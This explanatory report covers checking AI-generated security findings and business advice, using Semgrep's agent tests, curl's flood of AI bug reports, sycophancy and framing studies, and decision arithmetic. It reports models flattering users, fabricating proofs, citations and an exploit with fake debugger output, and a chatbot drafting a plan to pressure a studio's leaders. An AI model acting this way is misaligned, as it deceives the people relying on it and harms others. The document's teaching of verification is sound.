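# Verifying AI-generated findings before acting on them: software vulnerabilities and business ideas

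## What an AI-generated finding claims, and how often it is right

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, now read source code and report security flaws in it. They also recommend products, prices and customers to people who run or want to start a business. They write their answers in finished prose within minutes, and someone then has to decide whether to spend a week of an engineer's time or a year's savings acting on them. A *finding* is any statement by an AI model that someone might act on. *Verification* means testing a finding against evidence that does not come from the model that produced it, for instance by running the program to see whether the flaw occurs, or by asking real customers to pay. A *false positive* is a finding that turns out to be false.

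A *vulnerability* is a bug that lets an attacker do something the software's security rules should prevent. In an easy example from DeLancey's *Evaluating AI Vulnerability Detection* (2025), a web application shows a customer's report at an address that ends in the customer's name. If someone changes the name in the address bar, another customer's report appears, because the program fetches whichever report the address names without checking who requested it. Security engineers call this an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). A model that reads the code might report, "Any logged-in user can read any other customer's report."

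Suppose a founder asks a model for product ideas and it answers, "Freelance bookkeepers will pay €30 a month for a tool that chases their clients' late invoices." This claim is as short and as confidently worded as the sentence about reports, but proving it takes different work.

### Existence claims and claims about rates

The vulnerability claim is that at least one request, sent by a person without permission, returns someone else's data. One sound demonstration proves it, however many earlier attempts failed. For example, a tester logs in as customer A, requests customer B's report and gets it. A script or input that makes the bug occur on someone else's machine is called a *reproducer*, or proof of concept.

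A failed exploit attempt is much less conclusive than a successful one, because the tester may have tried the wrong input or used a test server with different settings. *Needles and haystacks*, an article from Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, concludes that a working exploit confirms that a finding is real, but a team that keeps only the findings for which a model could write an exploit will discard some real vulnerabilities.

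The demonstration does have to be sound. Sims points out in *AI Can Find Bugs, But Human Knowledge Still Proves Them* that a page that echoes back what a visitor typed has no cross-site scripting flaw (a hole that lets an attacker run scripts in other people's browsers) until someone gets a script to run there. The demonstration also has to work against the version and settings that people use.

Unlike a report of a vulnerability, a report that code is *safe* is a claim about every possible input. One counterexample therefore disproves it, and no number of tests that find no flaw can prove it.

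The claim about bookkeepers concerns what share of which bookkeepers will pay, at what price and by when. One bookkeeper who pays proves that such a customer exists, but one customer can't support a company. The share has to be estimated from a sample, which leaves a wide margin of error. If 100 randomly chosen bookkeepers get the offer and 10 pay, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.5% to 17%. If the business needs 12% to break even, that result doesn't settle whether to go ahead. If 20 get the offer and nobody pays, the result is still compatible with a true share as high as 14%.

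Those margins cover only chance variation in who was sampled. They hold only if the people in the sample resemble the rest of the market and next year's buyers behave like this year's. A *demand test*, in which real prospects must give up money, time or something else of value to show interest, reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

Many findings combine an existence claim with a forecast. For example, a bug report might include the prediction that "attackers are likely to exploit this within weeks." The reproducer supports only the claim that the vulnerability exists.

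### Why a well-written finding is weak evidence

Writing a detailed bug report used to take an afternoon with the code, so the detail was some evidence of good faith. Models can produce that detail as easily for a false finding as for a true one. Sims notes that a generated report can include a severity rating and a plausible-looking proof of concept even if the bug does not exist in the system people run.

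Some of the detail may be invented. This can be measured cleanly in mathematics, where the truth is known. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models try to prove statements that recent papers have refuted, so any claimed proof must be wrong. When the test was introduced in March 2026, models regularly claimed proofs. On the August edition, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra claimed none in 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said in the other 91 that it could not prove it.

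The best models have largely stopped giving confident but unfounded answers about proofs. Other models lag behind. On the October edition, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8%, while a model that always declined to answer would have scored 66.7%. These results don't show whether the best models have also improved in this way on questions about server settings or market sizes.

A model that invents nothing can still lack the facts needed to judge whether its finding is right. In security, these are mostly facts about the deployment. Sims lists several: whether the attacker's input ever reaches the dangerous line, whether the feature is switched on, and whether another layer rejects the input first. The source code alone is often not enough to determine them.

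In business, the missing facts are about the market. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, tested several models on seven common business tensions. The models mostly favoured differentiation over commoditisation, augmenting workers over automating their jobs, and the long term over the short term. Across thousands of simulations, Levina writes, they chose the same fashionable strategies almost regardless of context. If every company would have received the same advice, it carries no information about the company that asked. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers comparing such a model to a new MBA graduate or junior consultant.

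*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user or flatter them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models for it, including GPT-4o, partly on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post chosen, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. On general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed what the person had done or planned in 39% of cases, and the models did so 38 to 55 percentage points more often, depending on the model, according to The Decoder.

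In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues also found that people who received the sycophantic replies rated them higher in quality and trusted the model more. Someone who judges a finding by how convincing it feels may therefore be responding partly to the model's agreement with them.

Those models are old, and newer ones behave differently. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models, some released as late as early October 2026, on 20 everyday decisions. Each decision had two defensible options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh asked about both options to cancel out each model's own preference, and allowed only yes-or-no answers. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement was on average 24 points higher than with the neutral question, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

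The leading question "Luna is the better choice, right?" often made recent models less likely to agree. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less than under the neutral question. When "maybe?" replaced "right?", it agreed 14 points more. Parikh suggests that a test with one fixed phrase could make a model seem to resist leading questions when other phrasings still sway it.

Choosing a cat name differs from judging a business plan, because agreeing does no harm when both options are fine. Still, "I've decided to build this, is it a good idea?" is almost the same wording that raised agreement almost everywhere.

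Security verdicts also change with the wording of the prompt. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models identical code and changed only the text around it. In one trial, the prompt said that an automated analysis had marked the code either SAFE or VULNERABLE. When the label was VULNERABLE rather than SAFE, the share of vulnerable snippets that Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged rose by 28 percentage points, and the share of harmless ones it flagged rose by 32. For GPT 5.2, the same shares fell by 9 and 11 points.

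In another trial, every model flagged more code as vulnerable when the prompt was about the damage from a missed flaw than when it was about keeping the development pipeline moving. The models often changed their answer from "safe" to "vulnerable" without locating the actual flaw. Shahriar and colleagues classify these effects as framing and anchoring, not sycophancy, because no user states an opinion. The distinction hardly matters to someone reading the verdict, since the prompt influenced the answer either way.

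### From base rate to precision

How much a model's flag should raise anyone's confidence that a flaw is real depends on how common real flaws were to begin with. The *base rate* is the share of all claims of a given kind that are true. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the model flags. *Specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it doesn't flag. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are real, which is usually what someone with many reports to check wants to know. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) defines precision and recall in the same way.

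Bayes' rule connects them:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks 1,000 functions, 50 of which (5%) are vulnerable, it flags 45 of the vulnerable functions and 95 (10%) of the 950 harmless ones. Most people would describe this model as 90% accurate, but only 45 of its 140 flags are correct, a precision of 32%.

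The same model looks very different as the base rate changes:

| Base rate | Precision at 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 90% |

At a 5% base rate, raising sensitivity to 99% increases precision only slightly, to 34%. Raising specificity to 99% instead increases it to 83%. When most items are harmless, even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms, so a model improves its precision mainly by flagging harmless code less often.

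The calculation is easier to do in your head with odds. A base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. A flag multiplies those odds by the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, here 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, which gives 9 to 19, or 32% again. If a second check of the same quality also flags the item, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, the odds rise ninefold again to 81 to 19, or 81%. The gain is smaller if the second check tends to fail on the same items as the first, which is why it helps to look for evidence outside the model.

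The multiplier can also be close to one, in which case a flag barely changes the probability of a real flaw. In one set of trials, Shahriar and colleagues used 435 vulnerable snippets of C and C++ and 435 harmless counterparts, a base rate of 50%, and credited the same code to either a distinguished or an undistinguished author. Precision stayed between 49% and 55% throughout. At a base rate of 5%, even the best of these results would raise the probability of a real flaw only to about 6%. The conditions were harsh, since the models saw isolated snippets, could not run anything, and had only ten words to explain their answers.

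Bayes' rule also shows how much a failed reproduction lowers the chance that a flag is real. Suppose that chance starts at 32% and a tester can reproduce 80% of real bugs of that kind. After one failed attempt, the chance falls to about 9%. That may justify moving on to the next report, but roughly one in twelve flags dismissed this way would be a real vulnerability.

The same rule applies to business ideas, and a few companies know their base rates because they run A/B tests on thousands of ideas. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows some visitors the old version of a page and others a new version, then compares what they do. Kohavi (2022) lists the share of tested ideas that succeeded: 33% at Microsoft, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% at Airbnb Search. Most of the ideas failed even though people who knew these products well had thought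 them worth testing.

*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) examines how such low success rates affect what a positive result means. Its formula, reproduced in Analytics Toolkit's *False Positive Risk in A/B Testing*, uses Bayes' rule to calculate the share of statistically significant "wins" that are false, which is one minus precision. At a 10% success rate, 22% of wins are false. At Microsoft's 33% success rate, 5.9% are. These figures assume tests that detect 80% of real improvements and report an improvement only 2.5% of the time when there is none. Such tests are far more reliable than a model's opinion. The figures also concern changes to established websites. A new product has no such record, so its base rate is a guess.

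### Semgrep's 2025 test of two coding agents

Anyone who scans real code is in a similar position, because nobody knows in advance how many flaws it contains. Precision can still be measured by checking every finding and counting how many are correct. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) reports such a count for two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with the Sonnet 4 model and OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini. Semgrep's researchers ran the agents on 11 open-source Python web applications, totaling more than 800,000 lines, and asked them to find six classes of vulnerability. The researchers then reviewed all 445 findings by hand, testing most of them against the running software.

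| Class of flaw | Claude Code: real / reported | Codex: real / reported |
|---|---|---|
| Missing permission check on an object (IDOR) | 13 / 59 | 0 / 5 |
| Getting around the login or access rules | 6 / 58 | 5 / 37 |
| Reading files outside the permitted folder (path traversal) | 5 / 36 | 8 / 17 |
| Slipping commands into a database query (SQL injection) | 2 / 38 | 0 / 5 |
| Making the server fetch an address the attacker picks (SSRF) | 8 / 65 | 8 / 23 |
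| Running scripts in another user's browser (XSS) | 12 / 74 | 0 / 28 |
| All classes | 46 / 330 (14%) | 21 / 115 (18%) |

Semgrep calls the 14% and 18% "true positive rates". In statistics that term normally means sensitivity, but these figures measure precision. Sensitivity could not be calculated because nobody had a full list of the flaws in these applications.

These percentages are out of date because precision has since risen sharply. On IDOR flaws, Claude Code reached 22% in the 2025 test, while the models in Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reached between 68% and 89%. Other results from the 2025 test are less dated. Many of the IDOR findings looked correct on first reading and came with credible fixes, and only testing them showed how many were wrong. Precision also varied widely between applications. All ten of Claude Code's IDOR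 findings were real in one application and none of seven were in another, so an average of 14% would have misled the owners of both.

Three scans of one application with an identical prompt produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. So if a finding disappears from the next scan, someone may have fixed the flaw, or the model may have missed it.

Two things about the set-up could have made the agents look worse than they were. Semgrep sells scanning tools, so it has a commercial interest in the shortcomings of unaided agents, although it also credits them with about 20 high-severity discoveries. Semgrep also began its prompt by stating that several vulnerabilities of the same type had already been reported in the code. Given the experiments of Shahriar and colleagues, that wording seems likely to have encouraged the agents to report vulnerabilities. Semgrep used it throughout,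 so the results don't show how many of the 378 false positives it caused.

In the main experiment, Claude Code produced 330 findings for $114 in model fees, and a person then had to check each one.

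## What acting on unchecked output costs, and how much checking is worth

Whether those 330 checks are worth an engineer's time depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Someone might waste time and money on a false finding, or ignore a true one and leave a flaw in the software or let a competitor win the customers. Anyone who shares an unchecked finding also leaves the recipient to work out whether it is true.

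### Two companies that acted on AI output

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates welfare penalties. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's final report, dated July 2025, contained AI-generated errors, including references to academic papers that do not exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, told Fortune (2025) about alerting the press.

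Deloitte corrected the report and refunded a little over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract. In a letter of apology that did not mention AI, Deloitte (2025) admitted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. The department said the substance of the review still stood, so the refund was for errors that someone could have caught by spending a few minutes looking up each reference. The refund doesn't include the staff time spent on corrections or any damage to Deloitte's reputation.

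The sums were much larger at Krafton, a South Korean games company. In 2021 it bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game Subnautica, for $500 million. It also promised an *earnout*, a further payment of up to $250 million if the studio earned enough after the sale. By mid-2025 Krafton expected to owe about $192 million of it. Its lawyers warned the chief executive that dismissing the studio's leaders for misconduct would not cancel the debt and would expose the company to legal risk. He turned to a chatbot, which Fortune (2026) identifies as ChatGPT.

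Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger (2026) report in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* that the chatbot initially described the earnout as difficult to cancel. It later produced a plan to pressure the studio's leaders and lock the studio out of its own publishing platform. Krafton followed most of the plan and dismissed the three leaders. On March 16, 2026, a Delaware court ruled that Krafton had broken the contract. The judge reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the earnout period by 258 days.

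The two sides settled on July 1. Krafton did not disclose the terms, according to 문 (2026), in *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*, so its total cost is unknown. The Next Web's *Krafton agrees to pay Subnautica 2 bonuses after CEO who used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company agreed to pay bonuses to the studio's entire staff. The studio's departing chief executive said employees would get "significantly more" than the original bonus terms specified, according to PC Gamer.

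Fact-checking the chatbot's answers more carefully would probably not have helped Krafton. Its lawyers had already given the chief executive the decisive fact, and the chatbot's first answer pointed the same way. He went ahead anyway, and checking can't prevent a loss if the decision-maker won't change course.

### How AI reports overloaded curl

Curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its *maintainers*, who are responsible for the software and handle its bug reports, have spent much of the past two years checking other people's AI-generated findings. In April 2019 they started a *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. By the time it closed, they had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Daniel Stenberg, curl's creator and lead developer, on his blog, daniel.haxx.se.

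Every report needs *triage*, which means deciding whether it is real, new and urgent. In September 2025, curl had seven people for this work and received three or four reports a week (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). Assessing a report took from hours to several days and usually involved more than one of them.

Some of those hours went into investigating made-up vulnerabilities. In May 2025 someone reported a "novel exploit" in the way curl handles HTTP/3, a web protocol, and attached a proof of concept and the output of a debugging session. Stenberg described the case at a conference, as Brockmeier (2026) recounts in *Open source security in spite of AI*. The report looked credible, but the supposedly vulnerable function did not exist in curl and the debugging output was fake. Stenberg admitted he had spent far too much time on it.

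About one report in six once identified a real flaw. By early 2026, Stenberg put the figure at one in 20 or 30. Stenberg asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. Banning them did little, because anyone could open a new account the next day. The bounty program offered $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, and Stenberg suspected the money attracted them. The program ended on January 31, 2026.

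The first data after that suggested that ending the payments had made little difference, but the reports improved in March. Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se in April that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back at 15% to 16%, around its level before the AI reports. Curl had also changed its reporting platform twice, so several explanations are possible. But maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Better AI tools, or better use of them, therefore seem a more likely cause than anything curl did.

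The better reports created more work. By late May more than one arrived each day, about twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg was spending almost every working day on them. In his weekly letter, *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, he apologised to contributors because the reports had kept him from reviewing their proposed code changes. An invented report is often quick to dismiss, but a detailed and mostly correct one takes time to understand. In May the team received an AI scan of curl that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work they agreed with one, which they rated low severity. Three others described limitations already covered in curl's documentation, and the last was an ordinary bug.

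The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the month had gone fine. No emergency came up, and no worried company bought a support contract to get its reports read. Asked whether attackers had gained an advantage, he answered, "We don't know yet, but it would surprise me." The backlog the team had feared didn't appear when it reopened. Seven reports came in during the first week, and by the August 8 letter the team had confirmed one, again of low severity.

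This is some evidence that ignoring true findings for a month can do little harm, at least for curl, whose last high-severity vulnerability at that point dated from October 2023. A project that regularly has critical flaws could not count on the same result. The calm also didn't last. In October about ten reports a day arrived, and the team had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, according to the letter of October 24. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that in November a single email from an Anthropic scanning service listed 45 more.

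Many people have advised Stenberg to ignore reports that involve AI. He answers in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring, that all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI to some extent, and that a real flaw leaves users exposed however someone found it. The maintainers decided to share the work instead, and since October 26 they have asked people to file low- and medium-severity reports in curl's public bug tracker, where anyone can help. Stenberg concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws before a fix reaches users.

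A correct report can still waste time. In the same post, Stenberg complains about AI-found flaws that require a strange combination of options no real application is likely to use. Publishing a security notice for such a flaw protects nobody, but people all over the world then have to act on it.

Large companies have the same problem on a bigger scale. Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, cites figures from a talk about Microsoft's queue, which now receives around 10,000 submissions a month, ten times as many as before. The share with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and has fallen to 24%. An engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported problem doesn't exist, so Microsoft still spends at least 2,400 hours a month on these submissions, the full-time work of about 15 people.

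Ellis, who helped build the bug-bounty platform Bugcrowd, still thinks that missing a real flaw is worse than investigating a false positive. A false positive wastes an hour, but rejecting a true report leaves the flaw in place and discourages the researcher from reporting again. The next person to find the flaw may not report it.

There is less evidence about ordinary code contributions. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, who estimated that about one in four proposed code changes was "low quality or AI-generated". The estimate was close to one in three for projects with more than 50 contributors. These figures don't show how much of the reviewers' time was wasted, because the category includes good AI-generated code as well as bad code of any origin. Maintainers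 of the large projects, however, named burnout as their main worry.

### Calculating what a check is worth

Suppose that a finding is true with probability p. Acting on it brings a gain B if it is true and a loss L if it is false, while leaving it alone brings neither. The average result of acting without a check is

pB − (1 − p)L

This is positive when p is greater than L ÷ (B + L), so it makes sense to act on the finding above that threshold and drop it otherwise.

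A perfect check, one that is never wrong, allows you to act only when the finding is true. The average result is then pB. The check is worth the difference between pB and the better of the two choices available without it:

value of a perfect check = pB − max(0, pB − (1 − p)L) = min(pB, (1 − p)L)

If you would have acted anyway, the check saves you the loss on a false finding, which is (1 − p)L on average. If you would have dropped the finding, the check lets you collect the gain from a true one, which is pB on average. Decision theorists call the result the expected value of perfect information, and it is the most anyone should pay for any check.

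Suppose a model recommends a new product to a founder, who gives it a 30% chance of success. The founder gains $200,000 if it works and loses $60,000 if it fails. The break-even chance of success is 60 ÷ 260, or 23%, so building the product without checking is a reasonable bet. On average it earns 0.3 × $200,000 − 0.7 × $60,000 = $18,000. With a perfect check, the founder would build the product only if it was going to work, which raises the average to 0.3 × $200,000 = $60,000 and makes the check worth $42,000.

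Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a trial sale would succeed for 80% of good ideas (its sensitivity) and fail for 90% of bad ones (its specificity), and the founder builds only if it succeeds. The average result is

0.3 × 0.8 × $200,000 − 0.7 × 0.1 × $60,000 = $48,000 − $4,200 = $43,800

That is $25,800 more than the $18,000 from building straight away, so the trial is worth running if it costs less than $25,800. Compared with using a perfect check, the founder loses an average of $12,000 by dropping good ideas that fail the trial and $4,200 by building bad ones that pass.

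The value depends heavily on how likely the idea was to work in the first place:

| Chance that the idea works | Best choice without a check | Value of a perfect check | Value of the trial sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Drop it | $4,000 | $0 |
| 10% | Drop it | $20,000 | $10,600 |
| 30% | Build it | $42,000 | $25,800 |
| 50% | Build it | $30,000 | $7,000 |
| 60% | Build it | $24,000 | $0 |

A test has value only if at least one of its possible results would change the decision. At a starting chance of 60%, the trial sale has no value, because even a failed trial would leave the idea with a 25% chance, which is still above the 23% threshold for building it. At 2%, a successful trial would raise the chance only to 14%, and the founder should still drop the idea. Checking is most valuable near the threshold, where the founder is nearly indifferent between building the idea and dropping it.

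Nobody knows p exactly, but a rough range is often enough. If the founder believes the chance is between 20% and 40%, the trial is worth at least $16,400, so spending $5,000 on it is easy to justify. The formula treats every dollar alike. For a founder whose savings are at stake, losing $60,000 may hurt more than the dollar amount reflects, and L should then be higher. Researchers have run field experiments on a separate question, whether founders who test their ideas end up with better businesses.

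The formula also explains the invented reports at curl. The sender of one could gain up to $10,000 if the maintainers accepted it and lost almost nothing if they didn't. When L is close to zero, so is (1 − p)L, so checking was worth almost nothing to the sender, however much time it would have saved the maintainers. Ending the bounty lowered the sender's B but did not change L.

### When to act before checking

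If a decision is easy to reverse, the loss L is small, and so is the value of checking. A founder who can try the product for three weeks and then stop might lose $5,000 instead of $60,000. At a 30% chance of success, a perfect check is worth at most 0.7 × $5,000 = $3,500. Trying the product may also be a faster way than a separate study to find out whether anyone wants it.

Decisions that are hard to undo deserve more checking, but only up to a point. If failure would cost the founder $300,000, building without a check would lose money on average, and a perfect check would be worth $60,000. The check would still be worth $60,000 if the possible loss were $3 million, because the founder can always decline to build. When declining is better than building unchecked, a check is worth at most pB, the average gain from a good idea.

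Delay also costs money. If the check takes two months and a competitor would take $40,000 of the gain in that time, the founder loses 0.3 × $40,000 = $12,000 on average by waiting. This reduces the value of a perfect check from $42,000 to $30,000.

Some vulnerabilities are worth fixing before anyone has proved that an attack works. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides, puts the time to assess a report at hours to days and describes the fix as usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. In the example of the web application that may show one customer's report to another, suppose adding the missing permission check takes two hours and the finding has a 30% chance of being true. Even perfect verification would then save at most 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 hours of unnecessary work on average. Spending a day on a demonstration first would take longer than that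 and leave customers' data exposed for another day.

The two hours must include reviewing and testing the change, and L must cover the risk that it breaks something. Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* warns that automatically "fixing" code that only looks vulnerable can break features that worked as intended. Patching first therefore suits a small change that the team understands and can withdraw quickly. It suits a widely used library less well, since every security release makes work for the people who depend on it. A patch also doesn't show whether someone has already used the flaw to read customers' data, so the team still needs evidence before telling customers about a breach.

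### The estimate of $128,000 for one scan

According to a quotation in Stenberg's slides, an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 in model fees and returned 3,560 findings, which would cost $128,000 in labour to review. The figures come from an article by Contrast Security, which sells security software that monitors applications as they run. The article recommends that approach, and the company has a commercial interest in making scanners that only read code look expensive.

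Contrast's researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with basic instructions on 1.8 million lines of code, mostly Java. They assumed that a security engineer costs $72 an hour and needs half an hour for each finding:

3,560 × 0.5 hours × $72 = $128,160

The arithmetic is right and gives 1,780 hours, or about ten months of full-time work. But the half hour is an assumption, and nobody at Contrast reports having spent that time. The company calls most of the findings noise without saying how many were real. It describes two in detail, both rated critical and both harmless. In one, the model flagged a database query as open to attack, although the only value inserted into it was a constant in the code.

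Half an hour may be too little time to check a finding that looks plausible. If each finding took the hour or more that Microsoft's engineers need, review would cost at least $256,000. But an engineer can dismiss many similar findings together, and Contrast notes that not every finding deserves triage. Reviewing only the 1,000 findings that the model rated high in severity would cost $36,000, though Contrast found the model's severity ratings inconsistent in a second experiment.

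The second experiment is also the source of Contrast's claim that three scanners agreed on only 5% of their findings. The scanners returned 36, 8 and 19 findings on the same 50,000 lines. Because one returned only eight, all three could have agreed on at most 8 of the 59 distinct findings, or 14%. The published counts are also inconsistent. Contrast says that 42 of the 59 came from a single scanner and 3 from all three, which leaves 14 that came from two. Counting each finding once for every scanner that reported it gives 79, but the scanners returned 63. The counts may come from different runs, but until Contrast explains the difference, the 5% deserves little weight.

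Whether the triage is worth paying for depends on how many real flaws the list contains and what finding them is worth. The comparison between $315 and $128,000 doesn't show either. If leaving each real flaw in place would cost the company $10,000 more than fixing it, 13 real flaws, less than 0.4% of the findings, would cover the cost of the whole review.

The company can check a random sample before paying to review the full list. Checking 100 findings would cost $3,600. If five were real, the full list would very probably contain more than 50 real flaws, and reviewing the rest would be worthwhile. If none were real, the true share could still be as high as 3%, or about 100 flaws, so that result would not justify discarding the list.

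## Restating the output as a claim that can fail, and checking it on paper

Even a sample of 100 findings is hard to check if nobody can tell what would make each one false. No test can disprove "The report page may be vulnerable to unauthorised access, which could lead to data exposure", because "may" and "could" allow for any result. Someone therefore has to rewrite each finding as a claim that a particular result would contradict. After that, a text search or a little arithmetic is sometimes enough to reject it.

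### Writing a security claim

A testable security claim names the software version, the attacker, the access they start with, the boundary they cross and the effect a tester would observe:

*In [version and settings], [attacker] who starts with [access] can [cross this boundary], and [effect] shows it.*

For the web application that may show one customer's report to another, the claim could be: "In version 4.2 with default settings, a customer with an ordinary account can see another customer's report by changing the name in the web address." If the tester sees an error page instead, that attempt has failed, even if the error looks suspicious.

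Whether someone crossed a boundary depends on the access they started with. An administrator who opens both reports has done nothing the software should prevent.

Linux kernel developers enforce similar rules, listed on their *Security bugs* page. They refuse to process reports without an exact version, and "latest mainline" doesn't count because it means different code from one day to the next. They also want the conditions that trigger the bug, and they complain that AI-generated reports invent theoretical consequences. Their example of a verifiable statement is "this bug permits any user to gain CAP_NET_ADMIN" (the right to change network settings).

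### Writing a business claim

Suppose a founder asks a model for a business idea and gets this answer: "Sell an appointment-reminder service to independent dental practices for $99 a month. Missed appointments are a major pain point, and the market is worth $1.2 billion a year." The figures are invented for illustration.

Nothing that happens to the founder next month could contradict that advice. A testable version names the customer, the problem, the action expected, the price, the pass mark and the deadline:

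*Of [number] [customers] who have [problem], at least [pass mark] will [action] at [price] by [deadline].*

The founder might write: "Of 40 independent practices with one to three dentists and a receptionist who still phones patients to remind them, at least 5 will pay $99 for the first month within 30 days of getting the offer."

Each part of the claim rules out an excuse. If it left out the number of practices, the five sales could come from 40 offers or 400. If it left out the phone calls, the founder could dismiss every refusal as coming from a practice that didn't need the service. "Will pay" is a better test than "will be interested", because almost any polite reply would count as interest.

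The pass mark should come from the economics of the business. Suppose it costs the founder $100 in time and travel to pitch to one practice, and a practice that subscribes brings in $800 over the life of its subscription, after the cost of serving it. The founder then breaks even if one practice in eight subscribes, or 5 out of 40.

### Why the pass mark comes before the results

If only three practices pay, a founder who has spent two months on the idea will find it easy to call three sales encouraging. The table gives the chance of passing for different true shares of practices that would pay, assuming the 40 are a random sample.

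| True share that would pay | Chance of at least 5 sales | Chance of at least 3 sales |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (loses money) | 5% | 32% |
| 12.5% (breaks even) | 57% | 89% |
| 20% (makes money) | 92% | 99% |

Lowering the pass mark from five sales to three makes a losing idea about six times as likely to pass. A founder could sensibly choose three in advance if missing a good idea would be worse than pursuing a bad one. But a founder who chooses three after seeing three sales would probably have accepted two as well, so the test was unlikely to change the decision.

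The deadline needs the same protection. Even if only 5% of practices would buy, the founder would reach five sales after about 100 pitches on average, so a test with no deadline would eventually pass. Searching the results for a favourable subgroup also makes a pass by luck more likely. If the founder looks at five unrelated groups of practices, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 23%.

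With a pass mark of five sales, four counts as a failure even though it is hardly worse evidence. After a near miss, the founder can write a new claim and test it on practices that haven't had the offer, since reinterpreting the old result wouldn't add any information.

In security, the pass mark is an observable effect. A tester who hasn't written down which effect to look for may count any crash or odd message as confirmation.

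### Does the cited code exist?

The easiest check on a vulnerability report is to look for the code it cites. This is worth doing even when the claim looks complete, as it did in the false HTTP/3 report that took up so much of Stenberg's time in May 2025. That report, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025), named the version (curl 8.13.0), the attacker (someone running a malicious server) and the starting access (the victim connects to that server). It claimed the attack caused memory corruption and a crash in a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`.

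The details were even consistent with each other. The attached script sent long runs of the letter A, and the debugger evidence included a processor register filled with 41, the code for A, as a tester would hope to see after overwriting memory with that data.

According to a slide Stenberg published on daniel.haxx.se, the function, the debugger session, the crash and the register contents were all invented.

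Some of these false claims are much easier to disprove than others. Showing that the crash doesn't happen means building curl with HTTP/3 support, setting up the modified server and running the attack, whereas a search of the version 8.13.0 source code is enough to show that the function doesn't exist. The search should include the libraries that curl uses, because a real function with the ngtcp2 prefix would be in ngtcp2, which is a separate library. The title could have made a reader who knew the protocol suspicious, because stream dependencies were a feature of HTTP/2 that the designers of HTTP/3 left out.

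A missing function doesn't always mean the whole finding is false. The model may have read another version or got a name wrong, so it is reasonable to ask the reporter once for the file and line. Checking that the function exists catches less than it did in 2025, now that invented reports have become rare at curl, but it takes only seconds.

### Is the behaviour documented?

A report can be accurate in every detail and still not describe a vulnerability. *Motion to Dismiss for Failure to State a Vulnerability* borrows a test from American civil procedure, where a judge can dismiss a complaint that wouldn't entitle the plaintiff to anything even if every allegation were true. A maintainer can likewise assume that a report is true and ask whether an attacker gains anything the software should deny them.

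The answer depends on the *threat model*, which states who the attacker is, what access they already have and which boundary must hold. Curl's maintainers publish part of theirs in a disclosure policy that lists problems they don't consider vulnerabilities. The list includes flaws in curl's test programs. It also includes attacks that trick someone into typing a harmful command, because an attacker who can do that could just as easily get the victim to delete all their files.

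The list would have settled at least one of the 36 reports that Stenberg, writing as bagder, had collected in *AI slop security reports submitted to curl* by November 2025. That report was about a buffer overflow in a test server. Another presented curl's documented ability to read local files through `file://` addresses as a "local file disclosure" vulnerability.

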